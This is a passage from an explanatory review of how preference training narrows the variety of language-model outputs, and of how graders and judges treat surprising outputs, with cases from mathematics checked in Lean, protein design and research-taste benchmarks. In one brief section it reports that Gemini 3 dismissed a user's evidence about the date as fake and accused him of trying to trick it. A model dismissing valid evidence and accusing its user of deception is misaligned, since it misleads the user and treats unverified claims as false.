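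Shypula and colleagues report a similar advantage in creative writing, but their scoring weakens this result. They multiply the difference between two stories by each story's quality score, and a model judge rates both difference and quality. Two clumsy stories with quality scores of 0.3 and a difference of 0.8 get 0.07, while two polished stories with quality scores of 0.9 and a difference of 0.4 get 0.32. Before this adjustment, the stories by preference-trained models were less varied than the others, so the advantage may mostly reflect better writing.

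### Minority and contested positions

A model can give varied answers and still leave out a point of view. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and controversial subjects, the Think branch lost 78 per cent of its variety in meaning. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, and more than the Instruct branch's did. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the Think branch was expressing several positions or just inconsistent, and their measures don't identify which views had disappeared.

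In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measure positions directly. They distinguish the view a model gives by default from its ability to give a different view when the user asks for one. A strong default need not be a problem. An assistant can suggest a meat dish to someone who hasn't mentioned their diet, as long as it stops when they say they are vegan.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values, such as putting the group first and putting personal choice first. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one value in each of six such pairs, then repeated the training towards the other. At intervals, they tested the copies on new questions, some about areas of life that the training had left out.

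With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions, as intended. But they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the opposing side. When they failed, they gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt asked for. The same happened with DPO and with training on a reward model, and the problem was worse when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker.

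A model might fail to give the opposing answer because it can't identify that answer, or because it can identify it but doesn't follow the instruction. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues described a value to the models and asked which of the two answers expressed it. In most cases where a model couldn't follow the instruction, it also failed this test.

They then trained the most affected Llama models on recognition questions alone. After a few updates, the models' scores for both recognising and following the opposing view rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, while the default mostly stayed the same. The two tests had similarly worded instructions, which may have helped. Even so, the quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the opposing view hard to reach without erasing it.

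These experiments don't show how many positions commercial chatbots have lost. Developers normally train models on many goals at once, while Dierking and colleagues deliberately pushed their models in one direction. The loss also appeared later when the models wrote answers in their own words than when they answered multiple-choice questions. Because the questions were about values, the study doesn't show whether a model trained to favour building noise would stop suggesting the slate roof when a user asked for a less obvious explanation.

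### Similarity between different companies' models

A user who keeps getting the same idea from one chatbot could try another, but this helps only if the second gives different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times.

On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, averaged 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

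All the models had finished training, so the study can't show how much of the similarity came from human feedback. Jiang and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from one another's outputs.

Their figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured this using the original answers. Answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they shared a subject, format and style. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8. In Jiang's study, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some real convergence therefore remains, but it is smaller than the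 original scores suggest.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two main groups of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 answers from the original study and found the river in 90 per cent and weaving in only 3 per cent. The rest used many other metaphors, each of them rare. This is strong evidence that models favour one idea, but they still produced others.

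People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might favour the river too. Neither study includes human responses for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*Artificial Hivemind* also tested the reward models that guide training. It collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from reward models and model judges. The scores matched the human averages less well when people thought the answers were about equally good or disagreed strongly about them.

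When answers differ little in quality, random variation in the ratings matters more, so some of this weaker match is to be expected. But a reward model's arbitrary preferences can also reduce variety most in these cases, because training amplifies small differences in score.

### Ways to keep or restore variety

Developers can start with the examples they use for supervised fine-tuning. Skobelev and colleagues divided how often two of a model's answers match by how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means they are less varied. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four small models tested began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough human responses, all four had ratios close to 1. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' answers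 were more varied than the human programmers' answers. Training moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions.

This fits the results for Olmo 3, where training on examples from only two teachers coincided with a large loss of variety. But matching human variety doesn't make a model's answers correct. A model that perfectly reproduced what people say about bats would falsely call them blind as often as people do.

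In Diverse Preference Optimization, the model writes a pool of answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO typically trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin and colleagues instead train it to prefer the most unusual of the high-scoring answers to the most common of the low-scoring ones. If ten explanations for the missing swifts all scored well, and nine were about building noise and one was about the slate roof, training would favour the one about the roof.

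They tested the method by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random characters with a name, a city of birth and a job. The original model named the character Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. The new method made the details up to 30 per cent more varied than the original model's and up to 45.6 per cent more varied than those from ordinary DPO training. It also scored higher on quality than ordinary DPO. In a story task, variety rose by 74.6 per cent with about the same quality.

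Neither task has a correct answer, so these results don't show whether factual accuracy declined. The method also relies on the reward model's scores to identify good answers. If the slate roof explanation scored too low because it was unfamiliar, it might never be among the answers that training could favour.

Another remedy splits up the penalty in the training objective. Normally β controls both variety and closeness to the starting model. Slocum and colleagues give variety its own setting, α. For two possible answers, if a share p of raters prefers y, the best model is then:

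π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

If α equals β, this is the ordinary result. If 60 per cent of raters prefer building noise and β is 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the slate roof's share of answers from 1.7 to about 12 per cent. It also reduces the advantage of familiar answers. If the starting model gave one answer nine times as often as another and raters had no preference, their ratio would fall to three to one.

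Slocum and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The method made answers more varied with less loss of quality than the usual approach of raising the temperature, which soon produced strings that weren't words. The model also solved more of the difficult maths problems when it had several attempts. Quality fell when α was very high, perhaps because the model then also reproduced the raters' mistakes.

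For contested questions, Dierking and colleagues propose that the developer choose how often each position should appear and that training penalise the model for departing from that mix. In a preliminary test, this brought the mix closer to the target, and the model still learned to favour rewarded answers on another subject. The method depends on the developer choosing a suitable mix, and an even split would be a bad choice for a factual question such as whether bats are blind.

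Users who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 subjects and tested five rewordings of the request, such as telling the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés. All five made the answers more varied in meaning by most measures. Among answers whose idea was clear enough to label, the best rewordings reduced the share that used the most common idea from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The study didn't test whether the metaphors were any good.

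A more direct method is to ask for several answers at once, each with a probability. Zhang and colleagues proposed this in *Verbalized Sampling* to counter the bias towards typical text. A model asked for a single answer tends to give the most typical one, but a list has to include others. They reported that creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when models were asked for a single answer, and that factual answers were no less accurate.

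The metaphors for time also suggest that lists can bring out rare ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for one metaphor, but 132 of the 750 answers gave several. The models compared time to 37 things, 26 of which appeared only in those lists. Most of the lists came from five models, so others may have fewer alternatives to offer. If the parish council asked for five explanations with probabilities, the slate roof might come last. A low probability could just mean that the model seldom gives that explanation, so it would be a poor reason not to put a thermometer in the nest holes.

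## Cases in which an unexpected output was checked

Measuring the temperature in the nest holes would test the slate roof explanation, even if the model had given it a low probability or raters had found it implausible. Mathematicians and biologists have their own ways to test answers, and they have used them on outputs that nobody expected to be right. These cases show that a model's surprising answer can be valid, but not how often graders reject good answers, because people choose which outputs to check and mostly write about the ones that pass.

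### Results that experts did not expect

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems in mathematics. One paper gives a method for multiplying whole numbers in fewer steps than specialists thought possible.

The method taught in schools multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two numbers of n digits take about n² steps. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published an algorithm that takes about n log n steps. For numbers with a million binary digits, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. OpenAI's algorithm takes about

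n × (log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε = 2^−182 in the first version

For numbers with a billion binary digits, the formula saves less than one step in 10^54. Harvey (2026) explains in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that, in theory, the saving still grows without limit as the numbers get longer and eventually exceeds everything researchers had gained since 1971. Harvey adds that most of the other astonishing results in the release "were at least supposed to be true", whereas this one contradicted the widespread belief that n log n was optimal.

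Harvey called the new bound "utterly ridiculous" but examined it anyway, because OpenAI had a record of serious work. Harvey soon gave up on reading the paper and questioned the chatbot Claude Fable 5.1 about it instead. After two weeks, Harvey understood a small fraction of the argument and judged the result plausible. By comparison, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result in the release took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

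Harvey also expected that thousands of other model instances had read the paper and found no fault. Such agreement is some evidence, but the models may share a mistake, as repeated answers may. Harvey wanted a proof that a computer could check, but as of 20 October knew of none for this algorithm.

Experts had misjudged other problems too. Multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n^ω steps, and researchers had tried since the late 1960s to find the smallest possible ω. Many were extremely confident that it was 2, according to *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026). In November OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. A model that answered 9/4 before then would have failed a test that used 2 as the reference answer.

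The release also contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Many specialists had doubted the conjecture. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards a proof, never doubted it but found the paper almost unreadable. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which Moshkovitz compares the paper to the writing of someone on psychedelics and complains that its citations are often irrelevant. Those are reasonable grounds for suspecting a hallucination, but the proof came with a computer-checked version, so its validity didn't depend on how the paper read.

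### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule.

A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts from the definition of an even number as twice some whole number, so the two numbers are 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2a + 2b, which equals 2(a + b) by the rule for taking out a common factor. Since a + b is a whole number, the sum is even. If a step had replaced 2a + 2b with 2ab, no rule would have allowed it and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

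Lean's kernel accepts a proof if every step is valid and rejects it otherwise. It has no reference answer and doesn't estimate how likely the theorem is, so a valid proof passes even if it contradicts every expert. A model judge, by contrast, may rely on familiarity when it can't follow an argument.

People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they care about. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it. A misstatement that happens to be true is more troublesome, because a valid proof of it would pass and could be mistaken for a proof of the intended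 theorem.

Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. One of OpenAI's October papers, on the function that governs the spacing of prime numbers, runs to 199 pages, but the statement of its theorem takes nine lines in Lean and uses a definition from the standard library (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). By contrast, a recent computer-checked classification of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most important ones.

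A paper can also come with Lean code that proves something other than its main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture about commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

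Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in two others. None of the three papers had Lean code. A wrong sign is easy to miss in a long proof, but Lean would have rejected a formal proof containing one. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

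### The Fourier transform

OpenAI's result on the Fourier transform illustrates the whole process. The transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Engineers have computed it since 1965 with the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N log N operations for N samples, but nobody knew whether the log N factor was necessary.

OpenAI's October papers shaved a tiny amount off that figure. On 24 November the company published a full answer for linear circuits, the standard theoretical model, which Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. In a linear circuit, each operation takes two values that are already available and forms a weighted sum of them, such as three times one plus half the other. The paper proves two bounds:

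- No circuit can compute the transform with fewer than a constant times N × √(log N) operations.
- Some circuit needs no more than about N × (log N)^(1/2 + ε) operations, for any ε above zero, however small.

Maier calculates the possible saving for a million samples. The logarithm is roughly 20 and its square root roughly 4.5, so the best possible circuit would use at most four or five times fewer operations, before constant factors. MRI scanners and phones will keep the old method, because the model does not include data movement and allows weights impractical on real hardware.

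Both bounds have proofs in Lean, and the Lean statement is short enough for a person to read. It defines an operation, the cost of a circuit and the transform, and Maier found that these definitions match the paper. The Lean version omits a further result in the paper, about multiplying polynomials, so the check doesn't cover that result.

Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the proof on an ordinary Apple computer in about four hours. Ikesan found no unfinished steps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. To test the checker, Ikesan also changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the checker rejected the altered version. Someone with no reputation in the field could therefore confirm the result without understanding the proof. The rebuild used Lean's own kernel, so it would not have exposed a fault in the kernel. Lean has had such a bug, which is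 a reason to run important proofs through a second, separately written checker.

These cases don't establish how often surprising outputs are valid. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the release covers results on 372 of them, some only for special cases. There is no count of how many other attempts ended in a convincing but false proof. It is also unknown how many true results a sceptical grader would have rejected, because no such grader screened the results before release. OpenAI warned, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

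### Hallucinated proteins and invented measurements

In protein design, researchers have used "hallucination" as a technical term with a positive meaning, much as computer vision researchers did around 2000. Ivan Anishchenko and colleagues introduced the method in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (2021). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and they used a neural network that predicted the shape from the chain. They started with random chains, for which the network predicted no clear shape. They made one small change after another, favouring those that made the predicted shape clearer, until the network predicted a definite fold. The resulting chains were unlike those of natural proteins.

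The team made genes for 129 of these designs and put them into bacteria. Twenty-seven produced well-behaved proteins whose response to polarised light fitted the predicted shape, though that test shows only roughly what kinds of fold a protein contains. The team worked out the full structures of three designs by X-ray crystallography or nuclear magnetic resonance, and all three closely matched the predictions. In 2022 Basile Wicky and colleagues extended the approach to symmetrical assemblies of several chains, and crystal structures of seven designs also closely matched the predictions.

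About a fifth of the first designs passed the initial test, a good rate for sequences that began as random strings. Only the prediction that a proposed protein will fold in a certain way can be true or false, and a laboratory can test that prediction regardless of how novel the sequence is or how confident the network was.

*Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) reports the conclusions of the computational biologist Thomas Burger, who examined ten possible uses of generative AI in biology. Burger considers it fairly safe to let a model choose which drugs or proteins to test, because the ones it selects still have to succeed in a real experiment. A bad choice wastes time or discards a candidate that would have worked. It is riskier to let a model fill in missing data, clean up a signal or generate a comparison group, because an invented pattern then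 becomes part of the evidence.

The same could happen in the church tower. Suppose half of the thermometers in the nest holes stop working in July, and a model fills in the missing readings. If it has learned that slate roofs get hot, it may supply high temperatures, and the council would find support for the hypothesis in readings that were based on it. The suggestion was harmless as long as the council treated it as something to test, but readings filled in this way would be fabricated, and much harder to spot because they look ordinary.

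Generated data can also hide a real effect by adding distortion. Burger expects that the more common problem will be a step in a long computer analysis that alters real data without the researcher noticing, and that researchers will seldom have to choose between a fake discovery and a genuine one. One documented example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Its developers reported that it can produce "hallucinated structures" for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape, although low confidence scores can warn the user.

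Burger's article is an opinion piece, so it identifies risks without measuring how often they cause false discoveries. When Öz asked whether a hallucination could lead to a real discovery, Burger guessed that it could, as a laboratory mistake can, and said the result should meet the same standard of proof. That seems right, because once someone can test an idea, its origin is a poor reason to accept or reject it.

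### Events after the training data ends

A model can also reject a true statement because its training data is too old. In November 2025 TechCrunch reported a conversation between Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Google's new model Gemini 3. The model kept giving the year as 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, pictures and search results from 2025, its replies called them fakes and accused him of trying to trick it. He then realised he had not switched on its search tool. Once he did, the model found the date and gave the correct year.

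Some suspicion was reasonable, because users do try to deceive chatbots and fake articles are easy to make. But the model was wrong to treat a claim it couldn't check as false. A model judge without a search tool could make the same mistake when an answer mentions something more recent than both the judge's training data and the reference. If its training ended before October 2026, for example, it might mark down a correct answer about OpenAI's multiplication algorithm, since everything it had learned would support n log n. One conversation with a chatbot doesn't show how often graders make this mistake, but a search is an easy way to guard against it.

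### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

Research ideas are harder to judge because no search or proof checker can confirm a proposal in advance. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can at least predict what experts will think of a proposal. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that the researchers were strongly confident in, which left 92 pairs of proposals with one preferred in each pair.

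The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60 per cent of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would do so in 77 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent on average, but with only 92 pairs, a guesser would score between about 40 and 60 per cent 95 per cent of the time, so the model's result is only just distinguishable from luck.

TASTE measures agreement with experts who had not seen the proposed experiments carried out, so its scores are not the rate at which models reject good ideas. If a model preferred an odd proposal that would have worked, and the experts preferred a conventional one that would have failed, the model would be marked wrong. Keeping only confident judgments makes the labels more reliable, but it may also remove the proposals whose value is hardest to see. Humans scored 77 per cent, which implies that even a competent researcher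 would often disagree with the label.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged models' research proposals against later publications instead of experts' opinions. They gave six models a collection of research literature that ended in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and scored the proposals by how closely they matched what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models often matched the broad directions of that work but did much worse on specific approaches. This is a fair test of whether a model can anticipate a research community, but as a test of whether its ideas are good, it would penalise a valuable proposal that nobody else had thought of.

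Experimental results are a better test where researchers can get them. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design a series of experiments. A separate coding model, the same for every participant, ran the experiments and reported the results, so that programming skill would not decide the outcome. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem for comparison.

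The score is based on how much computing the experiments need, so a model that reaches the expert's result with half the computing counts as having twice the expert's "experimental taste". The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it did better than the best experts, though the size of its lead is uncertain.

The results of TASTE and TasteVal are compatible. TASTE compares pairs of proposals by expert preference, while TasteVal fixes the problem in advance and measures how efficiently a model makes progress on it. A model could be good at designing experiments but poor at choosing which problems matter. In TasteVal, however, an experiment that looked strange to an expert could still earn full credit if it worked. Checking this took up to 40 hours on a powerful AI chip for each attempt. A grader that screens out proposals beforehand saves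 that computing time, but then no one learns which of the rejected proposals would have succeeded.
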